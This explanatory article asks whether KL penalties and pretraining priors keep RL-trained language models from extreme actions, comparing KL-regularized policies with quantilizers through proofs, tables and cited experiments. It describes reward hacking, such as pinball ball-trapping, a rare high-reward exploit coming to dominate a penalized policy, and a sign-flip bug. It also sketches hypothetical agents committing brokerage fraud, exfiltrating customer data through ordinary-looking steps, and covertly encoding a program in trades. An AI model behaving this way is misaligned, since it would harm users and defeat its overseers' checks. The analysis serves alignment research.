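# Do pretraining priors and KL penalties keep language models from extreme actions?

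## What is the argument that staying close to human text keeps AI models from extreme actions?

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Its developers first train it to imitate a very large amount of human writing. Most then use reinforcement learning, which gives the model's outputs numerical scores and adjusts the network to favor outputs that score well. Many developers also subtract from the score a KL penalty, which grows as the model's probabilities differ more from those of an earlier version.

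Engineers adopted the penalty for practical reasons, but some writers on AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to do what their designers intend, think it also limits extreme actions. They argue that a model that stays close to human text will rarely do anything drastic, even under a badly designed score, because drastic acts make up a tiny share of what people do and write. The argument covers actions as well as prose because a model with access to a computer acts by writing text, such as a command that deletes files, an email, or an order to buy something. The probability of the act is then the probability of the text.

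### Imitation, then reward

In pretraining, a network learns to imitate human text by predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). Training adjusts the network's internal numbers to make the token the human actually wrote slightly more probable. After many such adjustments, the network can assign a probability to any text by multiplying together the probability of each token given the tokens before it. The probabilities it assigns before any training with rewards are the pretraining prior.

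Supervised fine-tuning trains the model further to imitate text, using a smaller set that the developers chose, such as good answers to users' questions. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) at OpenAI pretrained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on web text. For a story-writing task, they then fine-tuned it on a collection of books before training it with rewards.

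In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own outputs instead of human ones. Each output gets a score, and training makes high-scoring outputs more probable. Researchers call the model a policy in this setting, meaning a rule that gives each available action a probability. No formula exists for scoring most of what people want from a language model, so Ziegler and colleagues paid workers to pick the best of four candidate outputs and trained a second network, called a reward model, to predict their picks. They then trained the policy for two million episodes using scores from the reward model, which had learned from at most 60,000 human choices.

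Training is driven by a score called the proxy reward, which can easily differ from the true reward, meaning what the designers care about. When Ziegler's team trained a model to summarize Reddit posts, workers preferred its summaries to human-written ones 96 percent of the time, but the model had mostly learned to copy whole sentences from the posts. The researchers suspected that workers were checking for copying, which is quick to do, rather than judging quality as the team had intended.

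### The KL penalty

KL divergence (in full, Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Write π for the policy in training and π₀ for the reference policy, the fixed model that serves as the point of comparison. Then

KL(π‖π₀) = E over x drawn from π of ln( π(x) / π₀(x) )

The KL divergence is an average over outputs drawn from the new policy. The quantity averaged is the natural logarithm of how many times likelier each output is under the new policy than under the reference. The result is in units called nats.

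Suppose a prompt allows only two answers, an ordinary one and an odd one, and the reference policy gives them 99 percent and 1 percent of the time. A policy that gives each answer half the time has a KL divergence from the reference of 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.99) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.01), which is −0.342 + 1.956, or about 1.61 nats. A policy that always gives the odd answer has a divergence of ln 100, about 4.61 nats, while one that never gives it has a divergence of only 0.01 nats. The divergence is therefore large when a policy often does what the reference rarely does, but tiny when it merely drops a rare behavior. If the reference gave the odd answer one time in a million, a policy that always gave it would have a divergence of 13.8 nats, and each further factor of ten in rarity would add 2.3.

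The penalized objective puts reward and distance together:

J(π) = E[r] − β KL(π‖π₀)

Here r is the proxy reward, and β sets how much reward offsets one nat of KL divergence. Suppose the ordinary answer earns a reward of 1 and the odd answer earns 3.

| How often the policy gives the odd answer | KL (nats) | Average reward | J at β = 1 | J at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (the reference itself) | 0 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.02 |
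| 10% | 0.14 | 1.20 | 1.06 | 1.19 |
| 50% | 1.61 | 2.00 | 0.39 | 1.84 |
| 100% | 4.61 | 3.00 | −1.61 | 2.54 |

The best policy gives the odd answer about 7 percent of the time when β is 1, and practically always when β is 0.1.

The log ratios of an output's tokens add up, so a KL figure normally describes the whole output. For 24-token story continuations, Ziegler and colleagues aimed for a KL of 6 nats when the reward favoured vivid description and 10 nats when it favoured cheerfulness. They had noticed that runs with the same β could end at quite different KLs, so in some experiments they set a target KL, or KL budget, and adjusted β to reach it. They raised β by up to 2 percent per update when the KL was above the target and lowered it by up to 2 percent when the KL was below.

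Developers also have to choose an earlier model as π₀. According to Lambert's online textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, this is most often the instruction-tuned model, which has already had supervised fine-tuning on answers to requests, and sometimes a checkpoint from earlier reinforcement learning. The penalty therefore usually compares the model being trained with one that has had at least one more stage of training after pretraining on human text.

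### Why a strong optimizer of a flawed score goes to extremes

A hard optimizer searches all the actions available to it and takes the one with the highest score. That might be fine if the score were perfect, but an imperfect score, or proxy reward, is the sum of an action's true reward and an error. An action can rank first because it is very good or because its score is very wrong, and a wider search finds more of both kinds. True reward tends to have a ceiling (a summary can only be so good), while the error can be enormous for actions that the people who wrote the score never considered. So as the search widens, the top-ranked action is increasingly likely to be there because of an error in its score.

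Jaques, Gu and colleagues give a small example in *Sequence Tutor* (2016). They trained a network to write molecules as strings of letters and rewarded it partly for a high logP, a measure of how a substance divides between water and octanol that chemists use to judge possible drugs. The network could exploit the reward by writing the trivial molecule "N" repeatedly, or a long run of carbon atoms with an unrealistically high logP, so the researchers added penalties for strings shorter, and carbon runs longer, than any in the training data.

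A string of carbon atoms on a screen is harmless, but a system with more reach could do damage. For example, an agent might control a brokerage account and be scored on the account's balance at the end of the year. Careful trading would raise the balance somewhat, but falsifying the broker's records would raise it far more, and the score would not penalize the fraud. An extreme action here means one that scores very high on the stated objective, that the reference policy would almost never take, and that the designers did not want.

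Mild optimization means pursuing a goal only to a limited degree, so that the agent does not seek out extreme ways of achieving it. The best-known proposal is the quantilizer. It starts from a base distribution, a trusted spread of actions such as the trades human brokers make, ranks those actions by expected utility, and picks at random from the top fraction q. No action becomes more than 1/q times likelier than it was in the base distribution. If q is 1 percent, the agent trades better than a typical broker, and a fraud that brokers commit one time in a million happens at most one time in ten thousand.

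Quantilizing resembles the KL penalty because both start from a trusted distribution and allow only limited movement towards higher scores. Alignment writers who make this comparison treat the pretrained model as the base distribution and the penalty as a more elegant way of quantilizing.

### Where the penalty came from

The penalty was in use before the large language models it now helps to train. Jaques and colleagues trained a small network on 30,000 songs to predict the next note, then rewarded it for following rules of music theory, such as staying in key, resolving large leaps and not repeating a note too often. They also kept a frozen copy of the song-trained network and trained the rewarded network to stay close to it. When they trained a network on the rules alone, its melodies drifted until the frozen copy gave a typical note a probability of about 0.026, roughly the same as picking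 at random among the 38 possible moves. The runs that used the frozen copy stayed closer to the songs over three million training steps, and in a small online study people preferred their melodies to those of the network before reinforcement learning.

They wanted to keep what the network had learned from data and to keep its output varied. They also said that designers often cannot fully trust a hand-written reward.

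Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to pretrained language models. A model rewarded for positive sentiment wrote coherent stories with the KL penalty, but without it wrote exclamation marks and strings of unconnected words. The researchers write that the penalty is meant to keep some randomness in the policy, to keep the text coherent and on topic (which mattered because their workers judged only style), and to stop the policy from moving too far from the range of texts on which the reward model's scores are valid.

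A bug in the same project showed that fluent text can still be unacceptable. A code change reversed the signs of both the reward and the penalty, so training favored the worst-rated text while still keeping the model close to natural language. Because workers had been told to give sexually explicit continuations very low ratings, the model soon produced nothing else, however innocent the opening. The researchers were asleep and found out only when the run had finished.

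Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) wrote in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that the motivation for the penalty "is not widely understood". They argue that pure reward maximization leads to collapse, putting all the probability on the top-scoring text, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. Their companion post on the Alignment Forum, *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference*, describes a model that earned a reward of 1 for any text containing the word "Paris". It ended up repeating the word as often as it could, although one mention already earned the full reward. Korbak and colleagues argue that the penalty turns training into Bayesian updating, with the reference policy as the prior belief and the reward as the evidence.

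Readers of the post disagreed about what the penalty is for. One called it an optimization hack and saw nothing wrong with a model that always gives the best answer, provided it really is the best. Another thought people might never be able to give good feedback on very complex tasks, and valued closeness to existing data as a protection against Goodharting, which is optimizing a measure so hard that it stops tracking what it was meant to measure. The second view is close to the safety argument.

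The bluntest version of the argument includes the claim that the field adopted quantilization by accident, because outputs became incoherent without the KL penalty. That is a little unfair to the engineers, since Jaques's group and Ziegler's group were both concerned about errors in the reward from the start. But they were working on melodies, molecules, short story continuations and summaries. The step from "the reward model's scores go wrong on unfamiliar text" to "the model will not do anything drastic" came later.

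If developers acquired this safeguard by accident, they can lose it without noticing, and may already have. This can happen even if they keep the KL penalty. A developer can train in many stages and measure the penalty in each stage against the model from the previous stage, a practice called a reference reset here. Each stage changes the model only a little, but the changes add up while the outputs still read sensibly.

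### The four premises

Laid out in order, the argument has four premises, and the conclusion needs every one of them.

1. The reference policy rarely acts extremely. In the situations where people will use the model, long tasks with tools among them, the model as it stood before reinforcement learning has to give drastic and unwanted actions a very low probability. The ground for believing this is that the model learned by imitating people.

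2. Training keeps the model near the reference. The penalty, or something else that does the same work, has to hold the total KL divergence to a modest budget right to the end of training. Slowing the model's departure would not be enough.

3. Nearness limits extreme actions. A small average distance from the reference has to mean that no extreme action becomes much more common, including one that earns an enormous proxy reward. In the two-answer example, the cost of the odd answer in nats, multiplied by β, has to outweigh what the answer earns.

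4. Current training still works this way. Ziegler and colleagues described their recipe in 2019, and the models now in use may be the product of a different one. According to Lambert, most implementations of reinforcement learning from human feedback include the KL penalty as of 2026, but in Lambert's *Lecture 10*, from the course that goes with the textbook, the newer recipes for tool-using agents often leave it out.

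## What does a quantilizer guarantee, and what does the guarantee cost?

The third premise, that nearness limits extreme actions, has been proved for one kind of agent, the quantilizer. Jessica Taylor introduced it in 2015 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). *New paper*, MIRI's post announcing the work, gives the example of an AI system asked to cure cancer. The system might find that it can lower cancer rates by making another fatal illness more common. If that strategy is very unlikely under the base distribution, a quantilizer will rarely adopt it, even when a flawed utility function ranks it near the top.

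### How a quantilizer picks an action

A quantilizer ranks actions by a utility function U. It takes actions from the top of the ranking until they make up a share q of the probability under a base distribution p, then samples one of them in proportion to their probabilities under p. With q = 1, it copies the base distribution. As q shrinks towards zero, it becomes an ordinary maximizer over the actions with nonzero probability under p.

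If the last action on the list takes the total probability past q, the quantilizer counts only the part that fits. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example. A model can give a good answer or a mediocre one, each with a base probability of 49 percent, or a "hack" with a base probability of 2 percent. Their true scores are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but a flawed proxy scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so the hack narrowly ranks first. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 takes all 2 points of the hack's probability and 48 of the good answer's 49 points, then doubles both, to 4 percent and 96 percent.

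| q | Chance of the hack | Average proxy score | Average true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (copies the base) | 2% | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 0.5 | 4% | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| 0.1 | 20% | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| 0.02 | 100% | 0.64 | 0.40 |

Mild selection helps because the proxy distinguishes well between the good answer and the mediocre one, and those two make up nearly all of the base distribution. Lowering q from 0.5 to 0.02 raises the proxy score by only 0.02 but cuts the true score by more than half. Someone watching only the proxy would see no sign of trouble, so whoever sets q needs some idea of how rare the hacks are.

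### The bound and its proof

Write Q(a) for the probability that the quantilizer takes action a. For an action above the cut, Q(a) = p(a)/q, and for one below it, Q(a) = 0. The action at the cut gets whatever probability is left over. That is at most p(a)/q, because the listed actions, counted in full, have a base probability of at least q. So for every action

Q(a) ≤ p(a)/q

Now let c(a) be a hidden cost, meaning harm that the action does and that U leaves out. Assume that c(a) is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all the actions gives

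E_Q[c] ≤ E_p[c]/q

A 0.1-quantilizer therefore has at most 10 times the expected hidden cost of the base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer has at most 100 times.

In the earlier brokerage example, brokers commit fraud in one of every million decisions. Suppose each fraud costs $100 million. A quantilizer with q = 1 percent can raise the expected hidden cost per decision from $100 to at most $10,000. This bound holds even if nobody knows in advance what the harm would be, and even if the utility function ranks fraud above every other action, in which case a maximizer would commit it every time.

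But the bound is only a multiple of what the base distribution already does. If the brokers committed the fraud once in a hundred decisions, a 0.01-quantilizer could commit it every time without breaking the bound. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a toy calculation where a different kind of limit fails for a similar reason. It optimizes two flawed proxies over a small set of outputs whose average true reward under the base distribution is 0.31. Under the first proxy, unrestricted optimization raises the true reward to about 0.67 and then drives it down to 0.40, while a method limited to conditioning the model within a small budget ends at 0.60. The second proxy overrates a bad output that lies close to the base, and the limited method, with a budget of two, reaches a proxy reward of 0.87 but a true reward of 0.04.

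### Why no other rule does better

Taylor also proved that quantilizing is the best policy for someone who knows nothing about the hidden cost except that the base distribution keeps it low on average. A commenter on the short introduction *Explained simply quantilizers* considers this theorem more important than the general idea of staying close to a safe policy.

The proof starts from the requirement that, for every non-negative cost function, the agent's expected cost is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution p. Suppose some rule S takes an action a* with probability greater than p(a*)/q. If that action has a cost of 1/p(a*) and all others have a cost of zero, the expected cost is 1 under the base distribution but S(a*)/p(a*) under S, which is more than 1/q. So any rule that meets the requirement must take each action a with probability at most p(a)/q. A quantilizer gets the most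 utility under these caps by filling the highest-ranked action up to its cap, then the next, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1.

A designer might instead reward an agent for utility and add a bonus for resembling the demonstrations. Ryan Carey, then at Oxford University, points out the weakness of this in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (2019). An agent that maximizes such a sum usually settles on one action. If actions vary continuously, as the angle of a robot's joint does, the base probability of any exact action is zero, so there is no limit to how bad that one action could be. (A KL penalty behaves differently, since the policy that maximizes the penalized objective keeps its probability spread over many actions.)

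### When imitation or plain optimization gives the better guarantee

Taylor's theorems assume that whatever the utility function leaves out can only be bad. Carey drops that assumption. In Carey's framework, an action's true performance is its explicit reward U plus a hidden reward, which may be positive or negative. Carey assumes the hidden reward averages at least −k over the human demonstrations, because if a teacher leaves something important out of the instructions, the demonstrations should still show it. The best strategy has the highest guaranteed performance across all hidden rewards allowed by this bound.

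Suppose demonstrators earn an explicit reward of 10 on average, the top tenth of their actions earn 18 on average, and the best action earns 30 but appears only once in a thousand demonstrations. If k is 0.5, the guaranteed performance is as follows.

| Range of the hidden reward | Imitate | 0.1-quantilizer | Always take the best-scoring action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never above 0 | 9.5 | 13 | −470 |
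| Never below −3 | 9.5 | 15 | 27 |
| Never below −50 | 9.5 | −32 | −20 |
| Unlimited both ways | 9.5 | none | none |

The quantilizer is best only in the first row, where it guarantees its explicit reward minus k/q, or 18 − 5 = 13. In the next two rows, the hidden reward has a lower bound but no upper bound. The demonstrations can then contain enough hidden benefits to offset any loss elsewhere, so every action the quantilizer selects could be as bad as the lower bound allows. Carey proved that in such cases no strategy can guarantee more than the better of imitation and plain optimization.

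When the hidden reward has no limit in either direction, only exact imitation gives any guarantee. Any other strategy takes some action more often than the demonstrators did and another less often. The first action could carry an enormous hidden loss and the second an enormous hidden benefit. These would cancel out in the demonstrations, but the agent's strategy would produce a net loss.

Even modest hidden benefits weaken the quantilizer's guarantee. If actions can carry a hidden reward of up to 1, the guarantee in the first row falls by a further (1 − q)/q = 9, to 4. Most of the demonstrated actions might do a little unseen good, which could offset the harm from a few very harmful ones.

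This matters outside toy cases because people's ordinary actions may have large unseen effects. According to MIRI, Taylor noted that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions in the base distribution tend to have very high or very low expected utility. In *When to use quantilization*, a February 2019 forum post, Carey wrote that the last row is the right model for a fully general, autonomous agent, since its actions could have complicated effects far into the future. Carey thought the first row might suit some narrower tasks, provided that doing somewhat better than a human demonstrator is enough, that people put everything important into either the utility function or the demonstrations, and that the agent does not cut back on actions with huge unseen benefits. Carey left open whether any important task meets these conditions.

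A reply to the forum post *Quantilizers and Generative Models* says that the guarantee disappears if the hidden cost has no upper bound. This is too strong, because the guarantee can hold however costly a single action is, provided that the average cost over the base distribution is small and doesn't include large hidden benefits. The guarantee is still doubtful in practice, because that average is hard to measure when the worst actions are also the rarest.

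### Carey's three experiments

Carey also tried quantilizers on three simulated tasks with misleading proxy rewards. In the first, a car sits between two hills and should reach the finish as quickly as possible, but the proxy is how far right it is. In the second, a one-legged robot should hop forward without falling, but the proxy is how far it leans forward at the ankle. The third is a pinball video game. Its proxy is the ordinary score, while the true score subtracts a penalty for the share of time the ball spends trapped between two upper bumpers, a trick that earns points indefinitely.

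The demonstrations were 901 human attempts at the car task, 3,835 at the hopping task and 380 recorded games of pinball. To build a quantilizer, Carey ranked the attempts by proxy score and trained a neural network to imitate only the top fraction q. The results cover q = 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01, with five training runs for each. For comparison, Carey trained one network to imitate all the attempts and used reinforcement learning to train an agent to maximize the proxy.

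The reinforcement learning agents earned a high proxy reward but a low true one in all three tasks. The car stayed on the right-hand hill, the robot leaned forward until it fell over, and the pinball agent trapped the ball. The quantilizers did better.

The results against plain imitation were mixed. The 0.01-quantilizer clearly beat imitation at hopping, where people who leaned further forward also tended to hop better, but quantilizers with larger q were barely better than imitation. In the car and pinball tasks, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The abstract's claim that quantilization outperforms the baselines on these tasks is too strong.

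Pinball was the only one of the three where the quantilizer had a theoretical guarantee, because the hidden reward there could never be positive. Carey gives two reasons why the quantilizer might fall short in practice. It had only a sample from the base distribution, and the network only approximated the selected actions. Data must have been very scarce at the low end, since the top 1 percent of 380 games is about four games. A network trained on four games will also take actions that nobody took in them, and the bound does not cover those actions.

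### Hard tasks need a tiny q

A quantilizer can only choose actions that the base distribution could produce, so it does poorly on tasks where the base distribution almost never succeeds. Taylor gives an example in *Rényi divergence as a secondary objective*, which compares several ways of measuring nearness to the base distribution. Suppose a person and an AI can both solve Sudoku puzzles, but the AI cannot solve them the way the person does. If the AI learns to imitate how the person fills in the grid, it will usually get the puzzle wrong. A quantilizer built on that imitation will rarely solve the puzzle either, unless q is very low. Looser measures of nearness would let the AI solve it, but they would also let some grids become far more likely than under the base distribution.

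Unlike Sudoku, some tasks have harmful solutions. Suppose that one in 1,000,000 samples from the base distribution solves a problem, and that one in 100,000,000 solves it in a harmful way. Then 1 percent of the successes are harmful. A selector that filters only for success cannot lower that share, so it would produce about ten harmful solutions across 1,000 such problems.

Changing q does not help. With q at one in 10,000, the agent fails 99 times out of 100 and does harm at most one time in 10,000, but anyone who reruns it until it succeeds is back to a 1 percent chance of harm. With q at one in 100,000,000, the agent could choose the harmful solution every time if the score favors it. To do better, the designers need either a score that reflects the harm or a base distribution with a larger share of safe successes.

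The share of successes that are harmful may also rise as tasks get harder. Harder exam questions make it harder to pass honestly but no harder to steal the answers. If honest success in the example fell to one in a trillion while the harmful route stayed at one in 100 million, 99.99 percent of successes would be harmful. This is probably the most serious problem for getting superhuman work safely out of a quantilizer.

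Prompting a language model raises the same difficulty. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* considers asking a model trained on human text to continue a passage written by a good and extremely capable person. The prompt selects a rare part of human writing, and the rarer that part is, the more the probability of a bad continuation can grow. As with a quantilizer, conditioning on an event of probability q multiplies the probability of any output by at most 1/q. In a 2021 comment in *RyanCarey's Shortform*, Carey concluded that models such as GPT-3 can be viewed as quantilizers with very weak guarantees. Their q is the probability that a human would have written the prompt, which is tiny for almost any prompt of reasonable length.

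*Quantilizers and Generative Models* concludes that a quantilizer is more dangerous than its underlying model to the extent that it is more powerful. One reply argues that quantilizers should instead be compared with systems that optimize without any model of human behavior. They are meant to be safer than those systems when the training data is safe and the designers don't have to filter very hard. According to the reply, unsafe training data will probably matter more than the trade-off between filtering and safety. Both sides accept that the guarantee weakens as q falls, so the remaining question is how many useful tasks need only a moderate q.

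### Selection measured in bits

We can also measure a quantilizer's power in bits. Suppose we draw a long list of sample actions from the base distribution, using a fixed random-number generator so that anyone can reproduce the list. About one in every 1/q actions is in the top fraction q, so it takes roughly log2(1/q) bits to give the position of the first one. An optimizer that can output only about that many bits, plus a small constant for the instruction "take action number m on the list", can therefore match the quantilizer.

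The reverse also holds if the base distribution gives a probability of about 2⁻ⁿ to any strategy that takes n bits to describe. In that case, a quantilizer with q = 2⁻ⁿ does about as well as the best n-bit strategy. A q of 1 percent corresponds to 6.6 bits, and a q of one in a million to about 20 bits. Suppose people steer a coffee-making robot by joystick and succeed half the time. A model that imitates them and quantilizes at 25 percent is like one of those people with two bits of expert advice.

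A quantilizer is safe or capable only relative to its base distribution. Some people overlook this when they treat its equivalence to an output limit as a reason to give up on quantilizers. They argue that quantilizers inherit the problems of output limits, which alignment researchers had already considered as a way to make a powerful AI safe and had generally found unsatisfactory. Twenty bits from a superhuman optimizer might be enough to specify a dangerous program, if short programs are easy to reach. But when the base distribution consists of human behavior, the same twenty bits choose among about a million things that people might do, and a dangerous program could be far rarer than one in a million, however short its description.

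Quantilizing can also take a lot of compute. The obvious way to build a quantilizer is to sample repeatedly from a trusted model and score the results. One useful sample takes about 100 attempts at q = 1 percent, and about a million at q = one in a million. Each halving of q doubles the work and adds only one bit of selection. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* says this is likely to be uncompetitive with training a larger model for longer. A reply suggests training a second model on the selected samples, so that the sampling is done only once, although the second model would not inherit an exact bound.

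A commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers* thinks building a quantilizer from a language model "really shouldn't be hard", but expects it to perform too poorly to be useful. GreaterWrong's reference page *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

### Likely steps can make an unlikely plan

Everything so far treats an action as a single choice. An agent that works for hours makes thousands of choices, and it matters whether the quantilizer ranks whole plans or each step separately.

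Suppose an agent names two numbers between 0 and 1 and earns their sum, and the base distribution picks each number uniformly at random. If the agent applies q = 12.5 percent to pairs, it keeps those that add up to at least 1.5, and no pair becomes more than 8 times likelier than before. If it applies the same q to each number, it keeps only numbers above 0.875, and every pair it can produce becomes 8 × 8, or 64, times likelier. Applying q at each of T steps raises the cap for the whole sequence to (1/q)ᵀ. A writing agent that may double the probability of each token can make a 500-token text about 10¹⁵⁰ times likelier, so the cap no longer rules anything out.

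The danger is a harmful plan made up of ordinary steps. An employee might read a customer database, compress a folder and upload a file on a normal day, but taking those steps in that order to send the customer data to an outside address is theft.

A more extreme case is a trading agent that buys or sells one share every minute, with a coin flip as its base distribution. No single trade can become more than twice as likely, so each trade looks harmless, but a million trades can encode any million-bit file. If another computer logs the trades as ones and zeros and runs the log as a program, the agent has written that program. Coin flips would produce that exact sequence with probability 1 in 2^1,000,000.

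Quantilizing step by step multiplies a plan's expected harm by at most 1/q if that harm is the sum of the harms of its steps. The bound then holds for each step, and so for the total. The theft and the trading program don't meet this condition, because all of their harm comes from the combination of steps. Ranking whole plans restores the bound, but it spreads the agent's selection over the entire plan. At q = 1 percent, a thousand-step plan gets less than a hundredth of a bit of selection per step.

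## Is a KL-regularized policy a quantilizer?

A KL-regularized policy does not limit extreme actions the way a quantilizer does. A quantilizer limits how much likelier any single action can become, while a KL penalty limits only the average log of the increase, which can stay small even when one action has become a hundred thousand times likelier. The two kinds of policy behave alike when rewards vary little compared with the penalty weight β, but differ when a rare action earns a very large reward.

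### The best policy under the penalty

The penalized objective, J(π) = E[r] − β KL(π‖π₀), has an exact solution:

π*(x) = π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z

The best policy multiplies each output's reference probability by exp(r/β), which grows exponentially with the output's reward r. It then divides by Z, the average of exp(r/β) over the reference policy's outputs, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Researchers call this an exponential tilt.

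*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) includes a short proof. Taking logarithms of the formula and solving for the reward gives

r(x) = β ln( π*(x)/π₀(x) ) + β ln Z

Now average both sides over the outputs of any policy π and subtract β KL(π‖π₀). The reference probabilities cancel, which leaves

J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π‖π*)

The first term is the same for every policy. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the unique optimum.

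Z also cancels when we compare two outputs. The odds of one against the other are their odds under the reference policy multiplied by exp((difference in reward)/β). In the earlier two-answer example, the odd answer had reference odds of 1 to 99, and its reward was 2 higher than the ordinary one's. With β = 1, its odds grow by a factor of e², or about 7.4, which gives it the 7 percent probability stated there. With β = 0.1, they grow by a factor of e²⁰, or about 485 million.

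The formula is much older than language models. Physicists know it as the Boltzmann distribution, with β as the temperature. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces its use in control theory to Kappen (2005) and Todorov (2007).

### Reward as evidence

The formula is Bayes' rule, with π₀ as the prior, exp(r/β) as the likelihood and π* as the posterior, so the Bayesian reading by Korbak and colleagues is exact. The proof also shows that maximizing the penalized reward is the same as bringing π as close as possible to the posterior, which statisticians call variational inference. This reading explains why the penalty keeps text fluent and varied, because the posterior keeps every text that was possible under the prior and changes only the probabilities.

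The Bayesian interpretation gives the safety argument only limited support, because even a one-in-a-million prior protects only against weak evidence. When β is 0.5, a reward that is higher by 7 counts as 14 nats of evidence, which is enough to overturn one-in-a-million odds. If the reward is wrong, the evidence is false, and Bayes' rule provides no way to discount it.

Korbak and colleagues take the reward model as given, but they acknowledge that language models can exploit its errors. They also say the Bayesian view offers little guidance on choosing settings such as β, which here controls how much weight the evidence gets.

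### Where the KL penalty and the quantilizer meet

Both policies belong to one family, which Taylor set out in *Rényi divergence as a secondary objective*. The Rényi divergence of order α between a policy P and a base distribution Q is

D_α(P‖Q) = (1/(α−1)) ln E_P[ (P/Q)^(α−1) ]

As α approaches 1, this becomes the KL divergence, the average log ratio. As α goes to infinity, it becomes the log of the largest ratio. Raising α gives more weight to the actions whose probability has grown most.

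Taylor considered an agent that maximizes its expected score minus γ times this divergence. At α = 1, the result is the exponential tilt, with γ in place of β. At infinite α, it is a quantilizer, by the optimality theorem from the last section. Values of α between 1 and infinity give policies between the tilt and the quantilizer. A commenter on Taylor's post added that as α falls from 1 to 0, the agent moves from the tilt to a plain maximizer. A KL-regularized policy is therefore partway between a maximizer and a quantilizer.

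### An exploit with odds of one in a million

Suppose a reference policy gives ordinary answers (proxy reward 0) 90 percent of the time, good answers (proxy reward 1) almost 10 percent of the time, and an exploit (proxy reward R) one time in a million. Let β be 0.5. The ordinary answers keep a weight of 0.9, the good ones get 0.1 × e², or about 0.74, and the exploit gets 0.000001 × e^(2R). Dividing each weight by their total gives the probabilities.

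| Exploit's reward R | Chance of the exploit, KL-penalized optimum | KL of that policy (nats) | Chance of the exploit, quantilizer with q = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.025% | 0.41 | 0.01% |
| 5 | 1.3% | 0.51 | 0.01% |
| 7 | 42% | 5.4 | 0.01% |
| 10 | 99.7% | 13.7 | 0.01% |

At R = 3, the penalty works well. The exploit is 246 times as likely as before but still very rare, and nearly all of the policy's change is toward giving good answers more often. By R = 10, the policy chooses the exploit almost every time. The switch is abrupt because the penalty depends on how rare the exploit was to begin with. An event with a probability of one in a million lies 13.8 nats away, and at β = 0.5 each nat subtracts half a unit of reward, so the exploit becomes worthwhile at a reward of about 7.

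The quantilizer uses only the ranking of answers by reward. Once the exploit ranks first, the quantilizer chooses it one time in ten thousand, whether its reward is 3 or 3 million. The rest of its choices are good answers.

Developers can object that they would set a KL target well below 13.7 nats, so the two policies should be compared at the same KL. The quantilizer's KL is 2.3 nats in this example, because it makes good answers ten times likelier (ln 10 ≈ 2.3). Holding the KL-penalized optimum to 2.3 nats at R = 10 requires raising β to about 0.79. The exploit's probability is then nearly 20 percent, about 195,000 times its reference rate. A KL target does limit the exploit's probability, since at 2.3 nats no reward could push it much above 20 percent. With a fixed β, a large enough reward could push it arbitrarily close to 100 percent.

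The quantilizer guarantee also depends on designers choosing q in advance. Suppose the agent chooses the probability ratio instead, with a penalty of 0.5 for each nat of the *largest* log ratio, as in Taylor's formula at infinite order. At R = 10, it does best by making the exploit a million times likelier, because the penalty is 6.9 and the reward is 10. It then takes the exploit every time, though it is technically still a quantilizer, with q at one in a million.

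### Why sampling the reference policy gives no warning

Suppose the exploit's true reward is 0. At R = 10, the proxy's mean squared error over the reference policy's outputs is 0.0001, so the proxy looks very accurate. A team that inspected 100,000 of those outputs would have a 90 percent chance of never seeing the exploit.

Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, analyze a model of this kind with one good output and many bad ones that the reference policy rarely produces but an automated judge overrates. The judge's average error shrinks in proportion to the probability of the bad outputs, yet the tilted policy concentrates on them when β is small enough. Expert labels on ordinary samples rarely cover the bad outputs, so they fail to correct the judge. The researchers propose labeling outputs favored by policies optimized against the judge or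 against slightly different judges. In their experiments on clinical notes and on flattery of users, this reduced reward hacking where labels on the original model's samples did not.

Forecasts made before training can also miss a rare exploit. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove that the optimal policy's gain in average reward over the reference policy equals β times the sum of the KL divergences between the two policies in both directions. They also show how to estimate this gain using only samples from the reference policy, and the estimate converges to the true value as the number of samples grows. But in the example, 100,000 samples without an exploit would give a predicted average proxy reward of 0.45 at β = 0.5, while the true optimum at R = 10 earns 9.97.

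### What a budget of 10 nats allows

We can compare the guarantees without choosing a reward. For an event with a known probability under the reference policy, we can calculate how likely it can become under a policy whose divergence from the reference is at most 10 nats.

For a quantilizer whose largest log ratio is 10 nats, the probability can grow at most e¹⁰ times, or about 22,000 times. A one-in-a-million event reaches at most 2.2 percent. With a KL budget, the cheapest way to raise an event's probability from ε to p is to scale up everything inside the event equally and scale down everything else equally. That costs

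p ln(p/ε) + (1−p) ln( (1−p)/(1−ε) )

Setting the cost to 10 nats and ε to one in a million gives p = 76 percent.

Some useful measures lie between the two. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) uses one called coverage, which is the average probability ratio rather than the average of its log. The logarithm of coverage is the Rényi divergence of order 2. If that divergence is at most 10 nats, an event with prior probability ε has probability at most √(ε × e¹⁰) under the policy.

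| Event's probability under the reference | Largest log ratio at most 10 nats (quantilizer) | Order-2 divergence at most 10 nats | KL at most 10 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 2.2% | 15% | 76% |
| One in a billion | 0.0022% | 0.47% | 52% |
| One in a trillion | 0.0000022% | 0.015% | 39% |

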